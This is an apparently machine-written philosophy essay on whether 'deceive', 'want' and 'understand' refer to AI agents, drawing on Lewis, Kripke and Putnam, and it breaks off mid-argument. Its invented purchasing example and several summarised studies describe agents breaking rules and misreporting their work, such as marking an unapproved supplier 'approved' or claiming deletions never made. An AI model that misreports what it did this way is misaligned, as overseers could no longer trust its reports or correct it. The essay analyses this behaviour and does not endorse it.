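# What "goal-directed", "deceptive" and "understands" refer to when applied to AI systems

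## How people can agree about a system's behaviour and disagree about the word

People have long used words like "want", "deceive" and "understand" of one another and of some animals. Researchers now apply them, along with the more technical "goal-directed", to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model (software that generates text) works through a task step by step, calling on other software as it goes. People who disagree about whether the words fit often agree about everything the agent did. Philosophers of language call the relation between a word and what it picks out *reference*. "Madagascar" refers to an island, and "whale" refers to whales. If two people use "deceive" to pick out different ranges of things, they can watch the same agent do the same thing and, though neither has missed anything, disagree about whether it deceived someone.

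In an invented example, a company has a language-model agent do its purchasing and requires it to use approved suppliers. The agent's working notes list a certain supplier as unapproved, but its report to the manager lists that supplier as "approved". The manager signs, and the order goes through.

Three people then read the logs, and none of them disputes any entry. The auditor thinks the agent deceived the manager, because it had the true status on record and reported the opposite. She also thinks it wanted the order to go through and understood the rule it was breaking. The engineer who maintains the agent rejects all three claims and thinks the model produced the kind of line that purchasing reports usually contain. The head of purchasing agrees that the agent understood the rule, because the notes apply it correctly. But she sees nothing in the log that amounts to wanting, and she won't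 call the agent deceptive without that.

Experiments have produced logs similar to this one. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated organisations on tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a rule. A program determined from the audit logs whether the agent had broken it. A second model read 98 of the violations from runs where the rule was in an internal document and the agent had been told to complete the task. It found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The final reports often omitted the violation. In a case from *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent told to clear out a mailbox used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

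In some settings, though, concealment is not the usual pattern. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested procurement chatbots that were instructed to use certified vendors for large purchases, even though these charged nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. The chatbots openly mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. The invented agent, with its false report, would have been unusual there.

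### Which disagreements more facts would settle

Part of what divides the three observers is a matter of fact that the log happens not to record. Would the agent have reported the same if the notes had been different? Someone can edit the notes, run the agent again and see. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a way of training models so that their written reasoning bears on their answers, turns this kind of check into a number. For a question q, a written reasoning trace r and an answer a, the faithfulness of step i is

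log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same trace with step i altered. A large drop means that the answer depended on that step. In *Project Ariadne* (2026) the same idea applies to agents: the experimenter swaps one step of the reasoning for a step that contradicts it, lets the agent regenerate everything that follows, and looks at what becomes of the answer.

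For the purchasing agent, this test would not separate the engineer's account from the auditor's, because both predict that changing "unapproved" to "approved" in the notes would leave the report the same. The engineer takes the word for boilerplate, while the auditor thinks an agent trying to get the order through would write "approved" whether or not it was true. Separating the two accounts would require varying what the false word achieves, for example by rerunning the task with a form on which the supplier's status has no effect on the order. If the agent gives the true status there, and the false one only where the truth would block the purchase, that would be evidence against the boilerplate account. If it writes "approved" every time, the auditor would lose her best evidence. To test understanding, one could similarly give the agent a supplier whose approval lapsed yesterday, or one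 approved for furniture but not for software, and see whether it still applies the rule correctly.

Now suppose that all of these reruns come back and all three observers accept the results. They could still disagree, and two published papers show how. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models a set of 200 tasks in which something was broken, missing or irrelevant. With the file-reading tools out of action, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "agentic upward deception" and define it with a function Φ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

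Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of actions, goal)

that is, when the report presents a success that the record does not bear out. The definition has no clause about an intention to mislead. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, took over these tasks for their own failure cases and wrote down what amounts to the same inequality. They call the result "agent completion unfaithfulness". They treat the mismatch as a mismatch and not as evidence of intentional deception, and they give the ambiguity of the word "deception" as a reason for the new name.

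No rerun with edited notes could show that one of these names is right and the other wrong, since both pick out the same episodes. If the two groups fell out over it, they would have a *verbal dispute*, a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. (How to test for one is a matter for the discussion of explicit definition.)

Most real disagreements about agents are less purely about the word than this one. The labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tell annotators not to count a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer as deceptive unless further evidence supports deliberate misrepresentation, such as reasoning that a failed check should stay hidden. The invented notes contain no such evidence, so the purchasing agent would not count as deceptive under this rule, though it does under Guo and colleagues' definition. *Lessons from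 a Chimp* (2025) instead requires the deceiver to mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. The notes look like an accurate representation, if a line in a working file counts as private. Experiments can show whether an agent meets either condition, but not which condition the English verb "deceive" imposes, which is what the auditor and the head of purchasing disagree about.

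Saying that deception depends on what the agent believed does little to settle the disagreement, because people also disagree about the word "believe". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the link between deception and belief explicit, then points out that a language model's beliefs shift with context far more than a person's or an animal's. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that a language model "does not feel, or believe, or understand, or prefer", while *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire, agents built on language models can have both. The purchasing log would be unlikely to change either view.

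Chalmers (2025) holds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that there are several notions close to "belief" (belief₁, belief₂ and so on). Disputes over which of them is really belief are, in his view, at least partly verbal, but there can be a substantive dispute over which systems have each one. The same approach would suit "want". We could say that an agent wants₁ an outcome if it keeps adjusting its steps to bring it about, and wants₂ it if it also feels some urge towards it. Reruns could largely settle whether the purchasing agent wanted₁ the order to go through. The auditor and the engineer might agree about both want₁ and want₂ and still argue about "want". Chalmers's qualifier "at least partly" leaves open that this remaining argument is about more than usage.

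### What fixes the reference of a word

If one of the observers is using "deceive" wrongly, the obvious explanation is that their use departs from other speakers' practice. A *reference-fixing convention* is a shared practice that determines what a word refers to. For example, commuters use "the 8:15" to refer to the train scheduled for 8:15, even on days when it leaves at 8:40. For most words nobody has written the convention down, so philosophers have had to work out what it might be.

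*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) sets out the two standard theories of reference in their simplest form, and each corresponds to a possible convention. Under a *descriptive convention*, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever satisfies the description uniquely or best. If nothing comes close, the word refers to nothing. For example, flatmates who complain about "the milk thief" mean whoever keeps taking the milk, and if the carton turns out to leak, the phrase refers to no one. David Lewis's account of theoretical terms in science is of this type.

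On a *causal-historical convention*, a word refers to the kind of thing it was first applied to. Later speakers pick the word up from earlier ones, and it still refers to that kind even if everybody is wrong about what the kind is like. For example, people who believed that tomatoes were poisonous were still talking about tomatoes.

Both conventions have awkward cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had done the work that everyone credits to the logician Kurt Gödel. On the descriptive convention, a speaker who knows only that Gödel discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic would then be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", which Kripke thought plainly false. A simple chain back to the first use gives the wrong place for "Madagascar", which speakers once used for a region of the African mainland. People still take it to name the island even when they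 learn this. Speakers also differ in their judgements about the Gödel case. When Mallon and his colleagues put versions of it to American and Chinese students, the Americans were more inclined to give Kripke's answer.

Later work has mostly moved away from the idea that one convention governs every word. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for *natural kinds* (groupings whose members share an underlying nature that explains their common features) take a causal-historical reading in some conversations and a descriptive one in others. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) concludes from tests of usage that some such terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some hybrid. None of this research was about "deceive" or "understand", which may not name natural kinds. But it gives little reason to expect that stating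 what the word refers to would end the purchasing dispute.

People can also differ over how many of the claims associated with a word must be true of a thing before the word applies. On a *restrictive convention*, most or all of them must be true. On a *liberal convention*, the word can apply even if many are false. If somebody makes a loaf at home from a packet mix in a bread machine, a restrictive speaker won't call it home-made, because nobody measured the flour or kneaded the dough. A liberal speaker will, because it was made in a home kitchen and not a factory.

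Philosophers often treat descriptive conventions as restrictive and causal-historical ones as liberal. Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, follows the philosopher Shaun Nichols in doing so for convenience, but he also repeats Nichols's caveat that a descriptive convention can be more or less liberal, depending on how much of the associated theory has to be true. Of the three observers, the engineer is restrictive about every word at issue and the auditor is liberal about all of them. The head of purchasing, who need not treat every word alike, is liberal about "understand" and restrictive about "deceive".

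### Keeping an old word and extending it to a new case

Most of the philosophical writing on restrictive and liberal conventions is about whether a word still refers to anything once the theory around it proves false. This *retention question* does not arise for the purchasing agent. People once thought whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they kept the word and changed the theory. With "witch", they concluded instead that there were no witches. Mallon and colleagues find the same question in debates over whether beliefs exist, whether races exist, and whether "mass" kept its reference after Einstein changed physics. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, applies it to free will. When the theory of a thing proves deeply mistaken, those she calls *eliminativists* conclude that the thing does not exist, while *preservationists* conclude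 that it exists but differs from what people thought.

Nobody reading the purchasing log doubts that people sometimes deceive their managers. The observers are asking whether a word that already refers to some things also applies to a new sort of thing, which is the *new-case question*, and disputes about AI are mostly of this type. (Retention can come in by the back door. If an eliminativist about belief were right that no human being has ever had one, the question whether the agent had any would hardly need asking.)

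Someone who is liberal about the retention question, and so would keep the word "understand", need not be liberal about extending it to software. Suppose that "understand" follows a causal-historical convention and that its first samples were people who grasped what others told them. We could then keep the word after almost any discovery about what was going on in those people. But the word refers to whatever condition they shared, and if that condition turns out to be something found only in animal brains, the purchasing agent lacks it, however well it handles the rule. Under a descriptive convention, we might have to give up the word if the description proves false of people, but the word applies to anything that fits the description, whatever it is made of.

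*AI Wellbeing* describes a version of this disagreement among functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. If common-sense platitudes about belief specify the role, it follows more or less directly that agents built on language models have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists, who take the role from the scientific psychology of human beings, may deny this because these systems are so different from humans internally.

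Examining the first samples more closely doesn't settle new cases either. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki describe what philosophers call the "qua" problem, which is that a causal-historical account alone does not determine a unique referent for a natural kind term. Any sample belongs to many kinds at once. The first deceivers were human beings, but they were also animals, users of language, and things that caused false beliefs in others. The purchasing agent also caused false beliefs in others, but it isn't human, so whether it counts as a deceiver depends on which of these kinds the word refers to.

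*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a study in which 600 people read stories about newly discovered samples that matched a familiar kind on the surface but differed from it in deep structure, such as a water-like liquid that is not H₂O. An AI agent whose report reads just like an employee's but comes from a very different mechanism is a roughly similar case. However, a new sample can be compared with water's known chemical structure, and nobody has anything so definite for deceiving or understanding.

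There are at least five positions on how to answer the new-case question for the purchasing agent:

- On the restrictive position, "deceive" applies to the agent only if most or all of what people associate with deceiving, an intention to mislead included, is true of it.
- On the liberal position, the word can apply even though much of what people associate with it is false of the agent, so long as the agent is enough like the *paradigm cases*, the examples that speakers treat as clear instances.
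- On the purpose-relative position, the right convention depends on what someone needs the word for, so that a company deciding whether to keep the agent in service and a psychologist comparing it with a child could properly use different ones.
- On the explicit-definition position, people should state a rule for when the word applies, adopt it for a purpose, and check the agent against the rule.
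- On the position that favours continued argument, "deceive" has a real meaning that no stipulation can replace, and one of the observers may simply be wrong about it.

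## The case for restrictive conventions

Someone who says that "believe" applies only where most of the associated claims are true has to say which claims those are and how many count as most. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the standard method for this for scientific terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and extended it to words about the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

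### Lewis's method

Lewis's example is a detective in a country house. Mr Body is dead, and the detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill him. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody present has used these three names before, and all they know about X is what the detective says. They can still find out who X is, in three steps:

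1. Join everything the detective says into one long statement, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new terms and all the other words are ones people already understood.
2. Replace each new term with a variable and claim that something fills the gaps: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]. In the example this reads "there are three people such that the first was Body's partner, the second set a bomb in the attic…". Philosophers call it the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
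3. Look for things of which the statement is true. If it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. If it is true of nobody, the names refer to nothing. Lewis thinks the same if two different trios fit.

But the detective may have got a detail wrong. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37, the story as told is true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z never existed. Lewis therefore lets the names refer to the trio that comes nearest to fitting the story, as long as there is only one such trio and it comes near enough. He admits that near fit is hard to analyse, but thinks it is easy to understand.

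For words about the mind, the story consists of platitudes that everybody knows, such as that people in pain usually try to stop whatever is hurting them. Lewis takes every combination that contains most of these platitudes and joins the combinations with "or", because if he joined all the platitudes with "and", a single false one would leave "pain" without a referent. It follows that either there is no such thing as pain or most of our platitudes about it are true. Lewis called it a myth that anyone had ever introduced "pain" in the way the detective introduces "X", but his working hypothesis was that our words mean what they would mean if the myth were true.

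### How much is enough

To see how much depends on "most", take five claims about belief. The claims, their equal weights and the results below are all invented.

- The system revises the state when it gets evidence against it.
- The system combines the state with others to draw conclusions.
- The state guides what the system does in pursuit of its goals.
- The state lasts after the task is over.
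- The system can check the state by perceiving the world.

Suppose that the purchasing agent's record of the supplier as unapproved meets the first three of these claims and fails the last two. If the threshold for "believes" is three claims, the agent believes that the supplier is unapproved. If the threshold is five, the same agent doesn't believe it. In Lewis's construction, a threshold of three gives ten combinations of three claims, joined by "or", so the record needs to satisfy only one of them, and it satisfies exactly one. A threshold of five gives a single combination of all five claims, which the record fails.

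Requiring three of the five claims to be true is roughly where restrictive and liberal conventions meet, since three is only just "most" and two claims can still be false. Requiring all five is as restrictive as a convention can be, and it causes trouble even for human beings. Someone with severe amnesia, who loses new information within minutes, fails the fourth claim, so by this convention she would believe nothing she has learned today.

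The weights can be adjusted too. If the ability to perceive the world counts three times as much as each of the other claims, the agent scores 3/7, or 43%. If guiding action counts three times as much instead, it scores 5/7, or 71%. One claim could even be required. Lewis considers, without endorsing, the supposition that nothing comes near to fitting our psychology unless the belief that one is in pain never occurs without pain. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute to them.

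So Lewis's account is restrictive only when someone sets the threshold high or lets one unmet condition rule a system out. But it poses a problem for the head of purchasing, who thinks that the agent understands the rule and wants nothing. Lewis defines mental words together, partly by how mental states affect one another, and if everyday psychology fails as a whole, none of the words refers. The head of purchasing would have to argue that a system without wants still fits the whole closely enough.

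### How people dropped "phlogiston" and "witch"

Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought was present in everything that burns. They held that burning releases it into the air, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air can take up no more. A burnt metal leaves a powder, and they thought that heating this powder with charcoal restored the metal by returning its phlogiston. They were right that charcoal restores many metals, and right to group burning with rusting and breathing. But metals gain weight when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier explained the added weight as a gas taken up from the air, which he named oxygen.

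Now put a variable in place of "phlogiston" and look for a substance that combustible things contain and give off as they burn. Oxygen moves in the wrong direction, and nothing else does better. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis uses phlogiston theory as his example of one that comes nowhere near being true of anything. (The chemists' true claims were mostly about burning, so they help "phlogiston" only if we count everything that anyone said with the word.)

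People in early modern Europe who accused a neighbour of being a witch claimed that she had made a pact with the Devil and used magic to make people ill, kill cattle or spoil crops. Nobody had such powers, but the accused were real people who could serve as samples of what the word referred to. On a causal-historical convention, "witch" could have gone on referring to them, and people would have discovered that witches are ordinary people. Instead, most people eventually concluded that none of the accused had been a witch.

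Caruso, following Nichols, attributes the loss of both words to a restrictive descriptive convention. He infers this convention in hindsight, since nobody announced a threshold for counting as a witch. There is also a plausible practical reason for being strict about "witch". Courts treated a woman they found to be a witch as having done the alleged harm, so continuing to call the accused women witches would have kept suggesting that they were guilty of some of it.

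### Whether anyone believes anything

Stephen Stich used the same reasoning in 1983 to argue that there are no beliefs. Mallon, Stich and their colleagues later explained how such arguments work. The arguments start from a theory like Lewis's and add the premise that the sciences of mind and brain show everyday psychology to be so wrong that nothing comes close to fitting it. The conclusion is that "belief" refers to nothing, so beliefs don't exist.

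Paul Churchland had argued along these lines in 1981. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, gives examples of the laws at issue, such as that someone who wants something and believes an action will bring it about will take that action if nothing interferes. Churchland objected that everyday psychology leaves a great deal unexplained, has not progressed in twenty-five centuries and doesn't fit the sciences that seem likely to explain behaviour. Pinder points out that the argument does not depend on a threshold of 100%, because if the theory is radically false, nothing will reach a lower threshold either.

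How false everyday psychology is depends on what it claims, and people disagree about that. Stich and two colleagues took it to require that individual beliefs have effects of their own, and argued that certain neural-network models of memory don't meet this requirement. Stich reports that the philosopher Andy Clark thought one could assign effects to individual beliefs even in a network that stores them all on top of one another.

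In his 1988 reply, William Lycan was willing to give up "fairly large chunks of our commonsensical or platitudinous theory" of belief, and thought that we would still be talking about belief afterwards. He leaned towards a causal-historical theory of how the word refers. In terms of the five claims, Stich's conclusion follows if nothing in human heads reaches the threshold, but Lycan's view has no such threshold.

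Stich came to accept this objection, but he did not simply adopt Lycan's view. According to a review of *Stich and His Critics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he claimed in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) that there is no single correct account of reference. He thought that many relations hold between words and things, each useful for a different theoretical purpose, and that there is therefore no correct answer to whether the argument against belief succeeds. He and Michael Bishop added that "'belief' refers to nothing" does not by itself imply "there are no beliefs". According to Mallon and colleagues, Stich and Bishop claimed that this step needs a further premise, and that it is unclear how anyone could defend one.

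Stich's critic Frank Jackson replied that, of these relations, only the ones needed to capture what we assert bear on what exists. Michael Devitt, another critic, thought we should ask directly what exists, without appealing to reference. Stich's own models of the mind came to include "belief-boxes".

In the 2009 paper, Mallon, Stich and their co-authors also consider whether "belief" might refer differently for people with different intuitions about reference. If so, one philosopher could be right to say "beliefs exist" and another right to say "beliefs do not exist". Neither could tell whether they disagreed, because nobody knows which intuitions the other has across all the relevant cases. Mallon and his co-authors find this absurd and conclude that philosophers should stop arguing from theories of reference.

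If they are right, a restrictive convention about AI needs a better defence than the claim that the correct theory of reference demands it. Its supporters could try to show that machines lack something necessary for the word to apply, or they could recommend the restriction because looser usage misleads people.

### Language models without meaning or belief

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have intentions of that kind. They conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

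Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is in fact the kind used in cricket or baseball, and everyone else can see this and takes her to mean that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention must have helped to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and a speaker's intention must help to settle which community's conventions she is using. The intention can be implicit, as long as a thought about flying mammals explains why Sita said what she did.

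A language model first splits text into tokens, which are chunks chosen because they occur often, whether or not they are units of meaning. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector for "bat" is the same whether the word means the animal or the club. Training then teaches the model to predict the next token. The same kind of network can learn protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks the data as language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict a token.

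The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the two senses share a vector only where the word enters the model. In later layers the model mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about cricket and a sentence about caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that any set of vectors is still open to many interpretations, but someone could then ask why the same isn't true of the patterns of activity in Sita's brain.

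They answer several objections:

- Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a word's history of use is enough. If Lucy learns the name "Peano" from a web page that wrongly credits him with Gödel's theorem, she still refers to Peano, and a model trained on people's texts gets its names in much the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, with Kripke, that a borrower must intend to use the name as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not. Mandelkern and Linzen had foreseen this and thought that the intention would have to be very slight, so slight that they saw no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.
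- Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system's name for something refers to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", which is the name of millions of people. If the main source happens to be a famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.
- Piantadosi and Hill locate the meaning of some words in their role in reasoning, so that a model means "and" by "and" if it follows the usual rules of inference. The reply is that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern without meaning anything.
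- Lederman and Mahowald compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the copier preserves what Carson meant, whereas a model is sensitive only to statistics. If a community's sentences had the same grammar as ours but wildly different meanings, and everything else stayed fixed, a model trained on them would turn out the same.

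The reply to the photocopier comparison assumes that a community could mean something wildly different and still produce texts with the same statistics. It is hard to see how this could happen, since what people write depends on what they are writing about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs are useful. They compare a reader of these outputs to someone who finds that an ant has accidentally traced an English sentence in the sand. She gives the marks what they call an "ersatz meaning" by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them, and people can gain knowledge from language models in the same way. On this account, the word "approved" on the purchasing form had only the meaning that the manager gave it. She formed a false belief and signed the order, but the agent had not told her anything, true or false.

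*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022), which appeared the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives an earlier and more practical warning. It compares Bob, a man who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with BOT, a simple question-answering program that gives the same answer. Bob knows that someone is asking and roughly what she wants to find out, and he can check what he says. The model inside BOT produces words that are likely to come next. Someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about twinkling, and Shanahan thinks that predicting "Burundi" doesn't amount to knowing geography either.

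He doesn't object to people saying that their phone thinks it is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously. He worries that language models behave so much like people that users forget they are speaking loosely. His warning is a recommendation about usage, and he takes no position on what belief is. When he asks whether a system "really" believes something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works.

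Shanahan's recommendation was also about the programs of its time. He did not claim that these words could never apply to a system built on a language model. His main reason for not applying "belief" to the model was that it could not check its words against anything outside itself, and he allowed that a larger system might be able to. The invented purchasing agent can open the supplier list and compare it with its own report, so this reason only partly applies to it. But Shanahan also wanted a believer to share a world with other speakers and use "true" and "false" as they do, and being able to read a list does not meet that requirement.

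### What people gain and lose by withholding a word

Suppose someone tells the manager the agent "believes" that the supplier is unapproved. She will probably assume that the agent will still have this information next week, as an employee would. In the invented example that is false, because the record fails the fourth claim. A restrictive convention protects her from this mistake, and the five claims provide a way to measure how much. Each can be true or false of a system, which gives 32 combinations. If all 32 were equally common (they wouldn't be, since such features tend to occur together), the figures would be as follows.

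| Claims required for "believes" | Combinations that qualify, out of 32 | Chance that a given claim is true if the word applies | Chance that it is true if the word does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 48% |

The manager can safely infer each of the five claims from the word if all five are required, but if only three are required, she would be wrong about any given claim nearly a third of the time. This is the best argument for restrictive conventions about AI, because most people who hear that an agent believes or wants something can interpret it only by comparison with human beings, and will never see a test of the feature they are relying on.

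The last column shows the drawback. Under the strictest convention, the word doesn't apply to 31 of the 32 combinations, including those that lack only one of the five features. When a listener hears that a system has no beliefs, the odds that it has any given feature are therefore almost even. But people do draw conclusions from such denials. If the engineer says that the agent doesn't want anything, a colleague may infer that it won't look for a way round a blocked purchase. That inference is no safer than the ones the restriction was meant to prevent.

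The restriction also leaves people without a word for what the agent and an employee have in common. Shanahan accepts saying that a language model "stores" or "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But an encyclopedia does not revise an entry when it meets contrary evidence, or use the entry to fill in a form. The agent in the invented example does both with its record, so "stores" groups it with the encyclopedia even though it is more like the employee in those respects. Someone deciding whether to give the agent access to the company's bank account would need to know about those similarities, and would learn very little from hearing that it has no beliefs.

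## The case for liberal conventions

The usual argument for liberal conventions rests on the causal-historical account of reference, which Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the early 1970s. On this account, a word can still refer to something even if people's theory of that thing is mistaken.

### First samples and borrowed words

Raatikainen, in *Natural Kind Terms Again*, divides Kripke's version into two parts. First, somebody introduces a word for something by pointing at a sample or by describing it, which Kripke called a baptism. People who weren't there then pick up the word from people who were, and pass it on to others. A later speaker may be unable to recognise the thing and may have forgotten who taught her the word, but she still refers to it because her use goes back through other speakers to the baptism.

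Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms by "elm", because he was relying on other speakers who could tell them apart. Sometimes even the experts can't tell. Suppose Archimedes had picked up a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in his day, but that a modern chemist could easily tell wasn't gold. Putnam thought Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, because Archimedes used the word to mean whatever had the same hidden structure as ordinary pieces of gold, even though he had no idea what that structure was.

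Michael Devitt later amended the account. He proposed that a word gets its reference from many baptism-like occasions, since people keep applying it to things in front of them. If enough later occasions involve something else, the reference can shift, which would explain how "Madagascar" came to name an island.

### Robot cats

In 1962 Putnam imagined discovering that cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. "Cats are animals" would then be false. The philosopher Jerrold Katz thought we should then conclude that there are no cats. Putnam thought people would say that cats had turned out to be robots, and that "there are no cats" would suit a different discovery, such as that everyone had been hallucinating.

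McCormick applies this to her cat, Butters. If Butters and the other cats are all robots, she should change her idea of cats and keep calling him a cat. Mark Heller used the example similarly in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* (1996), to separate the concept people associate with a word from the things the word applies to. Someone who accepts this separation can agree that the five claims about belief describe our concept but deny that they determine which things have beliefs.

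Suppose neuroscientists found that people who understand a rule are only predicting, in some elaborate way, what usually comes next. Under a restrictive convention, it would follow that nobody has ever understood a rule, whereas under a liberal one, we would have found out what understanding is, much as Lycan thought we could find out what belief is. The liberal conclusion seems much more natural to me, but I am guessing what people would say after a discovery that nobody has made. There are real cases to compare it with.

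### What happened to "whale" and to the words people dropped

In 1735 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus classified whales as fish. In 1758 he moved them to the mammals, because they have lungs and warm blood and feed their young on milk. Taxonomists went on using the word "whale", and nobody suggested that whales had never existed. Sailors and naturalists had been using the word for the same animals all along, and those animals had a good deal in common.

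Chemists also kept the word "oxygen", although Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids. Iikawa and Sasaki point out that we still count him among its discoverers. The table compares these two words with three that people dropped.

| Word | What people had wrong | Was there a real kind behind it? | Was another word available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | It is a fish | Yes, roughly | No | Kept |
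| oxygen | It is the source of all acids | Yes | No | Kept |
| luminiferous ether | Light needs a material medium | Perhaps the electromagnetic field | Yes, "field" | Dropped |
| phlogiston | Burning releases it | No | Yes, "oxygen" | Dropped |
| witch | She has magic powers | No | None needed | Dropped |

McCormick lists three ways reference can fail even on a causal-historical convention. Something can go wrong at the baptism, something can go wrong along the chain of speakers, or the samples can turn out to have too little in common. "Witch" fits the last, since the accused had little in common except the accusation. Caruso thinks "phlogiston" would have failed at the baptism.

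Nineteenth-century physicists used the word "ether" for the medium they thought light travels through. According to the philosopher Stathis Psillos, whose view Iikawa and Sasaki report, they were referring to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field. If he is right, physicists dropped a word that did refer to something, presumably because "field" wasn't tied to the false theory. So the fact that people stopped using a word is weak evidence that it referred to nothing.

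Nobody yet knows whether the examples people call "understanding" belong to a single kind. The word "understand" will probably survive whatever psychologists discover, because it has no serious replacement in everyday talk about people. But software can be described with many other words, such as "processes" and "encodes", so people could easily keep "understand" for one another and not apply it to AI agents.

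### Machines that compute and fly but do not swim

For centuries, "computer" meant a person who did calculations, such as the people observatories employed to work out tables by hand. In 1950 Alan Turing could still explain digital computers by comparing them with a "human computer" who follows fixed rules. People called the new machines "electronic computers" and later dropped the adjective. They used the same word because the machines did the same job, and they didn't need to find out first whether the machines shared a hidden nature with human computers.

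This helps the liberal less than one might expect, because the word "computer" stopped referring to the clerks. Someone who says today that a firm has forty computers means machines, not staff. If the meaning of "understand" changed in the same way, everyone might come to agree that agents understand rules without settling anything the auditor and the engineer were arguing about.

English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. An aeroplane's fixed wings and engines differ from a bird's flapping wings about as much as a submarine's propeller differs from a fish's body and tail. English speakers just happen to be liberal about "fly" and restrictive about "swim". Russian speakers use a single verb, *plavat'*, for what swimmers and ships do, but not because they know something about submarines that English speakers don't. Ordinary usage therefore offers precedents both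 for saying that machines understand and for declining to say so.

Saying that an AI system "understands" has more consequences than saying that an aeroplane "flies". People expect a great deal of something that understands a rule, for instance that it will recognise an exception, whereas nobody who hears that an aeroplane flies expects it to behave like a bird in other ways.

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described how an accident can decide whether a word applies to something new. In his story, which Iikawa and Sasaki retell, a people called the Druids live on a remote island. One day they see an aeroplane in the sky and call it a "bird". If they had first found the same aeroplane wrecked on the ground, they would have called it a "house". Until that day they had used "bird" only for familiar kinds of things, and whether it applied to aeroplanes was indeterminate. Wilson compares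 words to thermometers, which work properly only under certain conditions.

Something similar may have happened with language models. Most people first encountered them as chatbots that answered questions, and described the chatbots with the words they use for people in conversation. Phone keyboards had suggested the next word for years, using much simpler software, and hardly anyone said a keyboard understood them. If the first widely used language models had only completed protein sequences, the auditor might now find it odd to say a language model understood a purchasing rule.

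Iikawa and Sasaki object that Wilson's view makes too many statements indeterminate. If someone in the sixteenth century pointed at platinum and said "this is gold", Iikawa and Sasaki want to call the statement false, but on Wilson's view it was neither true nor false. The objection is a good one for "gold", because gold and platinum already differed in structure and people could discover the difference. It is weaker for "bird", because the islanders could not have learned which word to use by examining the aeroplane.

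### How samples can exclude machines

Putnam's most famous example works against machines. On a planet called Twin Earth, the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but its chemical formula is a long one that he abbreviates as XYZ. People there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam nevertheless held that people on Earth were already referring to H₂O, and that XYZ is not water in their sense of the word. His rule was roughly this:

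x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the samples around here

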